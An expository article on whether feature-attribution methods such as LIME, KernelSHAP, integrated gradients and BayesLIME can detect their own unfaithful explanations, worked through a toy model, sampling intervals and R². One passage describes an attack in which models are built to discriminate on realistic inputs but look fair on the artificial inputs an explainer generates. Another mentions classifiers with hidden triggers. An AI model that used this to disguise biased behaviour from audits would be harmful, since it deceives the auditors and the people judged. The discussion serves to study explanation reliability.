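# Whether an explanation method can tell when its own explanations are unfaithful

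## What a self-fidelity check is and which errors it could catch

Many machine-learning models are too complicated for a person to follow. An explanation method (or explainer) is a procedure that takes a model and either an input or one of the model's internal states, and returns an account of what the model did. The account may be a list of words with weights, a heatmap over an X-ray, a short rule or a paragraph of prose. Doctors, auditors and engineers use these accounts to decide whether to act on a prediction, and sometimes whether to use the model at all.

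Explanations of a model's prediction can be wrong, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of one large family of methods, cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Someone who sees only one explanation can't tell whether it is wrong or whether other methods disagree with it. Some methods therefore return a number with the explanation, such as an error bar or a goodness-of-fit score. A self-fidelity check is a test of this kind that the explanation method runs itself, attaching an estimate of fidelity or error to each explanation. The usefulness of that estimate depends on which error it measures.

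### What explanation methods return

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin illustrate this with a model that predicts flu, where "sneeze" and "headache" count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A contribution has to be measured against something, so most methods fix a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of the features, such as an all-zero vector or the average patient. Sarpong and Commey report that changing the baseline from zeros to the mean can reverse the sign one well-known method gives to most features, even with the same model and input. They conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

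LIME, which Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced, randomly switches off parts of an input, records the model's output for each altered version, and fits a weighted sum to those outputs, with the versions closest to the original counting most. This weighted sum is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the explained model near one input, and its weights are the explanation. A method's neighbourhood is the distribution of altered inputs on which it fits and scores a surrogate.

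Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of methods on them. The features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present and the rest sit at the baseline. Add the features one at a time, in some order, and note how much v changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of that change over all d! orders of the d features:

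φ(i) = (1/d!) · Σ [ v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i) ], summed over all orders

A toy model shows what this does. Take three features that can each be 0 or 1, and the model f = 10·x1 + 8·x2·x3. The input to explain is (1,1,1), where the output is 18, and the baseline is (0,0,0), where it is 0. Three features have six orders:

| Order of arrival | x1 adds | x2 adds | x3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
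| x1, x2, x3 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **10** | **4** | **4** |

The values add up to 18, the full difference between the model's output on the input and on the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. Yet removing x2 alone lowers the output from 18 to 10, a drop of 8, while the attribution for x2 is 4. The arithmetic is correct. The two numbers differ because the product x2·x3 adds 8 only when both features are present, and the Shapley value averages over orders in which x3 is added before x2 and orders in which it is added after.

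Other methods explain a neural network's internal states. At each layer and position, the network holds a vector of numbers called an activation. An explanation of an activation might be a short list of learned concepts or a sentence in plain English, and one way to score the explanation is to try to rebuild the activation from it. How the activation affects the network's output is a separate question.

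### Fidelity, faithfulness and two things often mistaken for them

Users want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model's output or internal state really depended on. Faithfulness has no agreed formula. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviewed more than 110 explanation methods for language models and found that researchers usually define faithfulness by whichever metric they happen to use.

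Fidelity is what a program can measure, namely agreement between explanation and model on a stated quantity over a stated set of inputs. If the explanation E can itself produce a prediction, the usual form, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, set it out, is an average loss:

fidelity loss = (1/n) · Σ L( f(x), E(x) ), summed over the n inputs in the set

L can be squared error, the rate of disagreement or any other way of comparing two outputs. A fidelity claim depends on both the loss and the set of inputs. The toy explanation can be read as a small additive model, g = 10·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3. It equals f on the four inputs where x2 and x3 have the same value, and is too high by 4 on the other four. Someone who scored g only on the first four inputs would report perfect fidelity.

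Perfect fidelity on such a set would not establish faithfulness either. The model h = 10·x1 + 8·x2 also matches f wherever x2 and x3 agree, but it omits x3. Lyu and colleagues make a related point with sorting algorithms, which produce the same output as one another for any given input but use entirely different steps. Subhash and colleagues also found papers that use the same term, such as "fidelity", for different quantities, or different terms for the same quantity, so a published fidelity score means little without its formula.

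Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to separate it from faithfulness. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince no one. An explanation produced by asking people which features they would use themselves would be wholly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will take it for the model's real reasoning. They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, since a person who could tell what the model was doing would not need the explanation.

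The accuracy of the explained model is also separate from the faithfulness of the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class, so the classifier could well have learned to rely on it. The explanation looked absurd, but it was probably a faithful account of an accurate classifier that used words unrelated to either topic.

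*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), guidance published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes some of the same distinctions. Its "explanation accuracy" principle requires an explanation to correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. Its "knowledge limits" principle requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has sufficient confidence in its output. Because knowledge limits concern the system's answers, a system could meet both requirements without ever stating how far a reader should trust a particular explanation.

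### Three ways for an explanation to be wrong

Computation error is the gap between the explanation a method returns and the one it would return with unlimited samples or steps. Exact Shapley values need the model's output for every subset of features, which is more than a billion outputs for 30 features, so practical methods sample orders or subsets. In the toy model, a single sampled order gives x2 a value of either 0 or 8, while the exact value is 4. With n independently drawn orders, the estimate has a standard error of 4/√n, which is 0.4 for 100 orders. Checking the sum property doesn't reveal this error, because every row of the table adds up to 18, so an estimate from one order passes even though its value for x2 is off by 4.

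Fit error is the error that remains even when an explanation is computed exactly, because the explanation's form cannot represent what the model does. In any weighted sum, switching x2 off changes the result by the same amount whatever x3 is. In the toy model, the change is 8 if x3 is present and 0 if it is absent, so no choice of weights can reproduce it. More sampling makes the weights more stable but does not remove this error. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME has this limit. Where the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful sparse linear surrogate. Another example they give is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains images by the presence or absence of patches, so it cannot represent the effect of a tint.

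Target mismatch occurs when an explanation is accurate about something other than what the reader wants to know. A reader who takes "x2: 4" to mean "without x2 the output would be 4 lower" is misinterpreting a correct number. The choice of baseline can cause the same confusion, because each set of values is correct only for its own baseline. If the baseline is (0,0,1) instead of (0,0,0), x3 has the same value in the input and the baseline, and the exact Shapley values become 10, 8 and 0.

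In the toy model, the discrepancy between 8 and 4 is a fit error if the reader uses the three numbers to predict the output on altered inputs, since g gives 14 for the input without x2 and f gives 10. It is a target mismatch if the method was only meant to give an average over orders. A target mismatch can also occur without a fit error. An explanation that listed 10 for x1 and 8 for the pair x2 and x3 together would have no fit error, but it would still mislead someone who had the other baseline in mind.

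Much of the published criticism of Shapley values concerns targets. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some models and inputs, exact Shapley values give a non-zero score to a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction and zero to one that is relevant. Because these values are already exact, more computation would not fix them. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding an exact copy of a feature to the features being scored changes the attributions, even though the model's output on every real input stays the same. It also shows that KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, does not compute what its definition describes. The definition fills in absent features with values that are likely given the present ones, but the algorithm draws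 them without regard to the present ones. With unlimited samples, KernelSHAP would reach a stable answer, but for correlated features that answer would still differ from the one its definition describes. Under the definitions used here, this is a mismatch, not a computation error. An error bar from repeated sampling would miss it, because it measures only the distance to the stable answer.

An explanation of a model's internal state can describe an activation correctly and still include information that the output didn't depend on. Lyu and colleagues distinguish what a model encodes from what it uses, and cite work by Ravichander and colleagues in which language models encoded tense and number even though neither was relevant to the task's labels.

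### What a method can find out from its own materials

A self-fidelity check has to assess the particular explanation a reader is looking at, which most evaluation in the field does not do. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes a scorecard for the explanations that medical devices display, with separate entries for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Its trial compared two heatmap methods on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion, and one method's heatmaps matched the lesion's true position much better than the other's. A hospital could use this result to choose between methods, but a radiologist would learn little from it about one patient's heatmap, because an average error of 1 can mean an error of 1 in every case, or no error in nine cases and an error of 10 in the tenth.

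In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg called for measuring faithfulness by degree, down to single inputs, so that people could rely on a method where it works. They argued that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so critics will always find inputs where a method fails, and calling the whole method "unfaithful" is of little use.

Whether a method can supply this for itself depends on what it has to work with. It can query the model, measure its own residuals (the gaps between its account and the model's answers to those queries), and run again with fresh random draws to compare the results. These may be enough to estimate some of the three errors, while others may require something from outside: the reader's purpose, the distribution of real inputs, or a reference explanation to score against, which either takes more computation or is known independently. Sarpong and Commey list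 what the common evaluation metrics require beyond the model and the attribution, and their list divides in much the same way. Checking that attributions sum correctly requires nothing more, and neither does removing the top-ranked features to see whether the output changes. Other metrics need a human annotation, enough computation to retrain the model, or data built with a known shortcut, and an explainer normally has none of these when explaining a single prediction.

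Computation error looks the easiest to catch, because repeated runs scatter around the value the method converges to, and that scatter can be measured. A self-fidelity check can also catch some fit error. Ribeiro and colleagues made an early proposal for such a check in 2016, when they noted that LIME could estimate how well its surrogate matches the model on the samples it has drawn and show the user the result. That estimate applies only to the neighbourhood the samples came from, and the toy model shows how much error it can miss.

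Target mismatch is different, because the check usually lacks a fact about the reader or the data. Sometimes that fact is easy to supply. Once someone specifies that the question is what happens without x2, a single query, f(1,0,1) = 10, answers it. The harder cases depend on which inputs are realistic. Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two. A method that varies the features separately will query the model on combinations that cannot occur and use the outputs in its explanation. Kumar and colleagues also describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on a protected attribute for realistic inputs but not for the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the resulting explanations looked fair. A residual computed on those artificial inputs could be close to zero.

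## Checking that the explanation has been computed accurately

Computation error has two common causes. Some explanation methods move step by step from the baseline to the input, and steps that are too coarse distort the result. Others draw altered inputs at random, so the result depends on which ones they draw. Adding up the attributions can reveal the first kind of error. Checking for the second requires estimating how much the result would vary from run to run.

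### Adding up the attributions

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, a feature attribution method for neural networks. It follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. At each point on the line it takes the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. The attribution of feature i is its average gradient along the line, multiplied by the distance the feature travels:

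IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The exact attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness, and it is the same property as the local accuracy of Shapley values. A computer approximates the integral with an average over a finite number of points, or steps, so the total differs slightly from f(x) − f(x′), and the method can measure that difference. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, and they advise users to compare the total with f(x) − f(x′) and add steps if the two are not close. For a strongly non-linear translation model, they used 100 to 1,000 steps.

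The toy model f = 10·x1 + 8·x2·x3 shows how the check behaves, if the features may take any value between 0 and 1. On the line from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1), all three features equal α. The gradient for x1 is always 10, and the gradients for x2 and x3 are both 8α. A left-endpoint sum, which takes the gradient at the start of each step, gives these results:

| Steps | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total | Shortfall from 18 |
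|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 17.2 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 17.92 | 0.08 |
| Exact integral | 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 0 |

As the steps get finer, the shortfall disappears and the value attributed to x2 settles at 4. The effect of removing x2 is still 8, so extra steps don't help a reader who mistakes the 4 for that effect.

Even as a test of computation error, the sum can miss large errors in individual attributions. After ten steps the total is 4.4% short, which is within the 5% margin, but the value for x2 is 10% short. The percentage error in the total is smaller because the value for x1 is exact. Errors with opposite signs can also cancel. For the model 4a² − 4b², with input (1,1) and baseline (0,0), the output is 0 at both ends and the exact attributions are 4 and −4. A left-endpoint sum with a single step uses only the gradients at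 the baseline, which are both zero, so it returns 0 for both attributions. These add up to the correct total of 0, so the check passes even though both attributions are wrong.

Comparing the attributions themselves at two step counts would expose this. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) describes such a test for AlexNet, an image classifier, which measured the mean absolute difference between a 300-step result and results with 1 to 256 steps. In that test, 128 steps proved sufficient. This comparison takes more computation than checking a sum because it requires computing the finer result first.

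The sum also can't help in choosing between methods. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrating gradients along any path from baseline to input gives attributions that satisfy completeness, and that different paths give different attributions. Their example compares integrated gradients with Shapley values on min(x1, x2), with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley values are ½ each. Both pairs add up to 1, and they call a preference for either one somewhat subjective. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that the more recent path-based variants it covers all satisfy completeness too.

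### Why repeated runs disagree

LIME and KernelSHAP query the model on randomly altered inputs, so two runs on the same prediction usually give two different explanations. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a classifier that labels a photograph "Bernese mountain dog". LIME's computing time grew in proportion to the number of altered images, and a 20-second limit allowed only about 100. Three runs with that many images highlighted noticeably different parts of the photograph.

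The sum check is no use for KernelSHAP. The algorithm draws sets of features, records the model's output when only those features are present, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs by least squares. It forces the weights to add up to the full difference between the output and the baseline output, so the check passes after any number of draws. Suppose the first two draws in the toy model are {x1} and {x2}. The outputs, 10 and 0, fix the first two weights at 10 and 0, and the constraint gives the remaining 8 to x3. If the draws had been {x1} and {x3}, the 8 would have gone to x2. Both explanations total 18 and reproduce their sampled outputs exactly. Only a second run, or some other estimate of the scatter between runs, would show that the value for x2 could be anything from 0 to 8.

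### Deciding when to stop sampling

KernelSHAP originally came with no error bars and no guidance on how many sets to draw. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, supplied both. Their method relies on the variance of the result falling in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of sampled sets. They could prove this only for a modified version of the algorithm, but in their experiments with the standard version, variance multiplied by n stayed constant. While the program collects its n samples, it also computes separate explanations from small batches of m samples each. The spread among those explanations gives the variance for m samples, and the rate converts it:

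variance with n samples ≈ (m/n) · variance with m samples

Each attribution's standard deviation, the square root of its variance, gives a confidence interval for that attribution. Sampling stops when the largest standard deviation is below a fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. Covert and Lee suggest t = 0.01. Because the variance falls at a known rate as samples are added, the program can also forecast how many samples it will need.

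Suppose the program draws random orders of the features in the toy model instead of sets. The attributions range from 4 to 10, so the threshold is 0.01 × (10 − 4) = 0.06. After 100 orders, the standard error for x2 is 0.4, about 6.7 times the threshold. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of orders, so the program needs about 44 times as many, or about 4,400 in total.

An interval calculated from the spread of estimates can't show a bias that is the same in every run. Covert and Lee therefore ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction from census data and compared the results with a converged reference. Nearly all of the error was variance, and the bias was negligible. Their forecasts of the number of samples needed started too high and became more accurate as samples accumulated. Pairing each sampled set of features with its complement, the features it leaves out,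 cut the number of samples needed by a factor of nine on average across four datasets.

Pairing can eliminate the computation error in simple models. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that a single order together with its reverse gives the exact Shapley values whenever features interact at most in pairs. The toy model meets this condition. The order x1, x2, x3 gives the values 10, 0 and 8, the reverse order gives 10, 8 and 0, and their average is 10, 4 and 4. These two orders give the exact values, which 4,400 independent orders only approximate, so a correct error bar would have zero width.

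Mayer and Wüthrich also prove the convergence rate that Covert and Lee had conjectured for standard KernelSHAP, and give a formula for the size of the error. To test the formula, they ran KernelSHAP 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes on a function of four features. The formula matched the observed scatter well even at the smallest size, 256 samples. But four features have only 14 subsets that are neither empty nor complete, and 256 draws sample most of them many times, so the match is weak evidence for models with dozens of features. For larger problems, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) bounds the part of the error that such formulas leave out. With d features and bounded outputs, sampling on the order of d·log⁴d sets is enough to make that part negligible. The bound includes an unspecified constant, so it doesn't give a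 definite sample size for a particular model.

Working tools have adopted these stopping rules with some changes. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) compares the largest standard error with the spread of the attributions, much as Covert and Lee do. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, estimates the variance with a bootstrap, recomputing the explanation many times from random resamples of the sets already drawn. When it explains many predictions at once, it applies the threshold to the median across them, so almost half of the predictions could still be above the threshold when sampling stops. To tell whether a particular prediction is one of these, a user would need its own standard deviation.

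The bootstrap can also misstate the error when there are few features. Once the program has evaluated every possible set, the Shapley values are exact and their sampling variance is zero. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, points out that an ordinary bootstrap can still give a positive variance, because it treats the sets as independent draws and ignores that their number is finite. Aanes proposes a bootstrap that accounts for this, and in two simulations with life-expectancy data it did as well as or better than an existing correction.

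### Credible intervals from a single run

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which attach an interval to each attribution without separate batches. Both treat the surrogate as a Bayesian linear regression. For each perturbation z, meaning an altered version of the input, they assume

f(z) = φ·z + ε, where ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ²/π(z)

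Here φ is the list of attributions, and π(z) is the weight that LIME or KernelSHAP gives to the perturbation z. The term ε is the difference between the model's output and the linear formula's weighted sum. This difference comes from the formula's misfit rather than from measurement noise, because the explained model normally gives the same output for the same z. The regression nevertheless treats ε as random.

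Bayesian regression starts from prior distributions for φ and σ², which Slack and colleagues make deliberately vague, and updates them with the model's outputs. The updated distribution for φ is centred on the explanation that LIME or KernelSHAP would have given, and its spread provides a credible interval. If the regression's assumptions hold, the attribution has a 95% probability of lying inside its 95% credible interval.

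The same equations estimate how many more perturbations an explanation needs. After S perturbations, the number still to run is

G = 4s² / (π̄ · (W/c)²) − S

where s² is the surrogate's weighted squared error so far, π̄ is the average weight, W is the wanted distance from the centre of the interval to its edge, and c is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Halving W takes four times as many perturbations in total. Slack and colleagues tried this on 100 images of the handwritten digit 4, starting from 200 perturbations each. The estimated requirement ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting and up to 20,000 at stricter ones, and the intervals then came out close to the requested widths. Any fixed number of perturbations would have been wasteful for some of these images and far too small for others.

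In their main test, they computed 95% intervals using 100 perturbations per explanation and counted how often the intervals contained the value that the same method reached with 10,000 perturbations. The models they explained were random forests for criminal records (COMPAS) and loan applications (German Credit), and neural networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (ImageNet).

| Data | BayesLIME, % inside the interval | BayesSHAP, % inside the interval |
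|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5 | 87.9 |
| German Credit | 96.9 | 89.6 |
| ImageNet, four classes | 91.4 to 94.8 | 89.2 to 94.6 |
| MNIST, seven digits | 95.2 to 97.2 | 90.1 to 98.4 |

BayesLIME's intervals contain close to 95% of the values throughout. BayesSHAP's intervals are too narrow on COMPAS, where about 12% of the values fall outside instead of 5%. These results also depend on the vague priors. On images of the digit 4, BayesLIME's coverage fell from about 96% to 72.2% under a strong prior belief that the surrogate's error was tiny, and several other strong priors made the intervals so wide that they contained every value.

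The experiment used the method's own long-run answer as the reference, since nobody knows the true attributions for such models. Good calibration here means that the interval predicts that long-run answer. The experiment could not test whether the answer is faithful to the model.

### An interval can shrink to zero around a poor explanation

Slack and colleagues prove a proposition that distinguishes convergence from fidelity. As the number of perturbations grows without limit, the attributions converge to the weights of the best-fitting weighted sum, and the interval around each shrinks to zero. The variance of the error term ε instead converges to the squared bias of the linear model, which is the misfit that remains even with the best possible weights.

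Both halves of the proposition are easy to compute for the toy model. Assume that the surrogate includes a constant, that each feature is switched on half of the time, and that all perturbations count equally. The best weighted sum is then −2 + 10·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3. It misses the model's output by exactly 2 on every one of the eight possible inputs, sometimes above and sometimes below. The standard error of the weight for x2 is 4/√N after N perturbations. For a run that happens to land on the right centre, the two kinds of uncertainty look like this:

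| Perturbations | 95% interval for x2 | Size of the surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 to 4.8 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 3.92 to 4.08 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.992 to 4.008 | 2 |

Removing x2 from the input has an effect of 8, which lies outside all three intervals, and more sampling only excludes it more firmly. A narrow interval shows that the computation has converged. Warning of a poor fit comes from the error term, which a display of attributions with error bars leaves out.

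A wide interval is more ambiguous because its width grows with the surrogate's misfit and shrinks with the number of perturbations. With equal sampling, a strongly curved model gets wider intervals than a nearly linear one. Slack and colleagues show this by using BayesLIME to explain two artificial functions, one linear and one non-linear, with 25 or 250 perturbations. The interval was widest for the non-linear function with 25 perturbations. A user who knows the sample size can therefore learn something about fit from the width, but less as the sample grows.

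They also ran an experiment with a known right answer, using a function of two variables with a different linear formula in each quadrant. They took the coefficients of the relevant quadrant as the true explanation. Explanations with narrower intervals tended to be closer to the truth. This is a favourable case because the function is perfectly linear around most inputs, so a linear surrogate has little error left once it has converged. They concede that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP may miss the behaviour of highly non-linear models. They also expect both methods to remain vulnerable to models built to look fair on artificial inputs. For such models, more sampling would only narrow the interval around a misleading attribution.

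Some separate evidence supports the error term. Slack and colleagues turn it into a score, the probability density that the regression assigns to an error of exactly zero. For 15 images of digits, they generated explanations with varying numbers of perturbations and kept the best one, judged by this score for BayesLIME and by ordinary fidelity for LIME. They then masked each chosen explanation's top-ranked features and asked 31 people to guess the digit. People guessed wrong 30.7% of the time with BayesLIME's masks and 25.7% with LIME's, so BayesLIME had identified somewhat more informative parts of the image. Both methods share the same central estimate, so the advantage probably came from choosing better among explanations. Both the score and the more familiar R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that a surrogate reproduces, measure fit on the sampled perturbations.

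Agreement between runs can also have a source other than the model. Zhao and colleagues designed BayLIME to make LIME more consistent by adding prior knowledge, such as earlier explanations of similar inputs or a heatmap from another method. With a single feature, its attribution is a weighted average:

attribution = [λ/(λ + αwn)] · prior value + [αwn/(λ + αwn)] · LIME's estimate

The weight λ represents confidence in the prior, n is the number of samples, and α and w set how much each sample counts. Zhao and colleagues explained house-price predictions 200 times and measured how well the feature rankings agreed. With no informative prior, BayLIME was indistinguishable from LIME, and both were very inconsistent below about 200 samples. Informative priors raised the agreement because every run used the same ones.

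That breaks the link between scatter and computation error. Suppose the prior puts x2 at 0 in the toy model and receives half the weight. Repeated runs with 100 perturbations would cluster around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, while LIME without the prior would scatter around 4 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Zhao and colleagues warn that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

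Imperfect priors can still improve an explanation. One test used two traffic-sign classifiers with hidden triggers, small patterns that force a chosen output. The priors came from a tool that tries to locate the triggers. An overlap score of 1 would mean that an explanation marked the trigger exactly. The tool alone scored 0 and 0.150 on the two classifiers, and LIME alone scored 0.385 and 0.599. BayLIME, which combined LIME with the tool's priors, scored 0.406 and 0.637.

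### Errors that more queries do not reduce

All of these sampling intervals are computed as if v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are present, were known exactly. Conditional Shapley values fill in absent features with values that are likely given the present ones, so the explainer has to estimate v(S) from training data. If that estimate is poor, drawing more sets brings the explanation closer to the wrong values. The bootstrap that Aanes proposes, for instance, holds the method of estimating v(S) fixed and measures only the variation from drawing sets.

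Olsen (2023), in *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations*, measured this error in a simulation with eight correlated features, 1,000 training points and 250 test points. The distribution behind the data was known, so the true Shapley values could be calculated. The largest errors occurred at the test points furthest from the centre of the training data, and the same points had large errors under every estimation method. Those outer regions contain few examples from which to learn how the features depend on one another.

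The pattern is partly a matter of scale, because predictions far from the average have larger Shapley values and Olsen measured absolute error, which tends to grow with those values. Most methods still identified the influential features, so Olsen is less worried about people who only want a rough ranking than about those who use the values in further analysis. An explainer could easily report an input's distance from the centre of the training data alongside the sampling interval, although the centre is a poor reference point when the data form several clusters.

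Other recent work puts intervals around attributions to capture further sources of variation. *φ-Table* (2025) lists several, including the random perturbations, the background data that stand in for absent features, and the explained model itself, which would differ if trained on other data. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) compares its intervals with the variation in attributions across models retrained on resampled data. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives intervals for the contribution of a whole type of input, allowing for finite samples and for variation in the data and the fitted model. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) studies a feature's importance across a population. In a simulation with 500 observations, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true importance 91%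 to 96% of the time.

Two intervals labelled "95%" can therefore measure different kinds of uncertainty. An applicant who wants to know why a particular bank's model refused a loan is asking about one fixed model, so variation across retrained models is irrelevant. A researcher who wants to learn from the attributions which factors predict default needs to know whether retraining the model would change the answer. The same attribution could have a very narrow interval for the applicant's question and a very wide one for the researcher's.

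## Measuring how well the explanation fits the model

A sampling interval can shrink to zero even when the explanation misdescribes the model. To detect that kind of error, an explanation method has to compare its surrogate's predictions with the model's outputs. Methods that fit surrogates have already recorded those outputs, so scoring each explanation takes almost no extra computation. The meaning of the score depends on which inputs are included, how they are weighted, and whether the surrogate has to reproduce the model's numerical outputs or only its decisions.

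### LIME's loss and R²

LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), summed over the altered inputs z

The weight on z is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/h²), where D(x, z) is the distance between z and the original input x, and the kernel width h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalises complicated surrogates, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to allow at most K features. LIME picks the K features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

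The weighted squared error that remains after fitting is a measure of fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it could be shown to users and also used to choose the form of the explanation. For example, a decision tree might replace a weighted sum that fits a prediction badly. They left choosing the form this way to future work.

A squared error of 4 means little without knowing how much the model's output varies. R² puts it on a common scale:

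R² = 1 − [ Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² ] / [ Σ π(z) · (f(z) − f̄)² ]

Here f̄ is the weighted average output. A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than always predicting this average has an R² of 0.

For the toy model f = 10·x1 + 8·x2·x3, with all eight inputs counting equally, the best surrogate is −2 + 10·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3:

| x1, x2, x3 | Model | Surrogate | Model minus surrogate |
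|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 18 | 16 | 2 |

The mean squared error is 4 and the variance of the outputs is 37, so R² is 1 − 4/37, or 0.89. If the first coefficient is raised from 10 to 100, the best surrogate becomes −2 + 100·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3, which is still off by 2 on every output. Its account of x2 is as wrong as before, but R² rises to 0.998 because the variance has grown to 2,512. Nearly all of that variance now comes from x1, which a weighted sum describes perfectly.

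A low R² can also mislead. If the model were 0.08·x2·x3, the best surrogate would have an R² of only 0.67, although its predictions would be off by no more than 0.02. Someone who wants to know whether the misfit could change a decision needs the error in the output's units. That error is 2 for both the model with coefficient 10 and the one with coefficient 100.

### Choosing the width of the neighbourhood

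If D is the ordinary straight-line distance between lists of zeros and ones, D² is the number of features switched off. Each further feature switched off then divides an input's weight by the same factor, and a narrower kernel has a larger factor. In the toy model this changes both the explanation and its score:

| Factor for each feature switched off | Surrogate's weight for x2 | Typical error | R² |
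|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all inputs count equally) | 4 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 7.2 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 99 | 7.92 | 0.08 | 0.997 |

As the neighbourhood narrows, the weight for x2 approaches 8, which is the effect of removing x2 alone. The narrow surrogate is the better explanation for a reader who wants to know that effect, but a worse guide to larger changes. The surrogate for a factor of 9 is −6.48 + 10·x1 + 7.2·x2 + 7.2·x3. Its R² drops from 0.97 to 0.71 if all eight inputs count equally. The equal-weight surrogate's R² drops from 0.89 to 0.79 when scored on the narrower neighbourhood. An explainer that can set its own kernel width could therefore report a higher R² by choosing a narrower neighbourhood.

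In the extreme case, the neighbourhood shrinks to a single point and the surrogate reduces to the model's gradient there. The fit is then perfect, but it may carry no information about any other input. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves this for polynomials of arbitrary degree. For any finite set of other inputs and any choice of labels for them, some polynomial produces those labels and still has the right output and gradient at the explained input. Learning anything about other inputs from the gradient therefore requires knowing something more about the model, and the paper shows that it is enough to know that the model's gradients are smooth and bounded.

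### No method fits best on every neighbourhood

Differences in neighbourhood also account for much of the disagreement between explanation methods. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular feature attribution methods all fit a weighted sum to the model near an input. The methods differ in how they alter the input, and in whether the weighted sum has to match the model's outputs or its gradients:

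| Method | How it alters the input | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Switches features off, with closer versions counting more | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Switches features off, with weights that yield Shapley values | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Singles out one feature at a time | Outputs |
| C-LIME | Adds random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Gradients |
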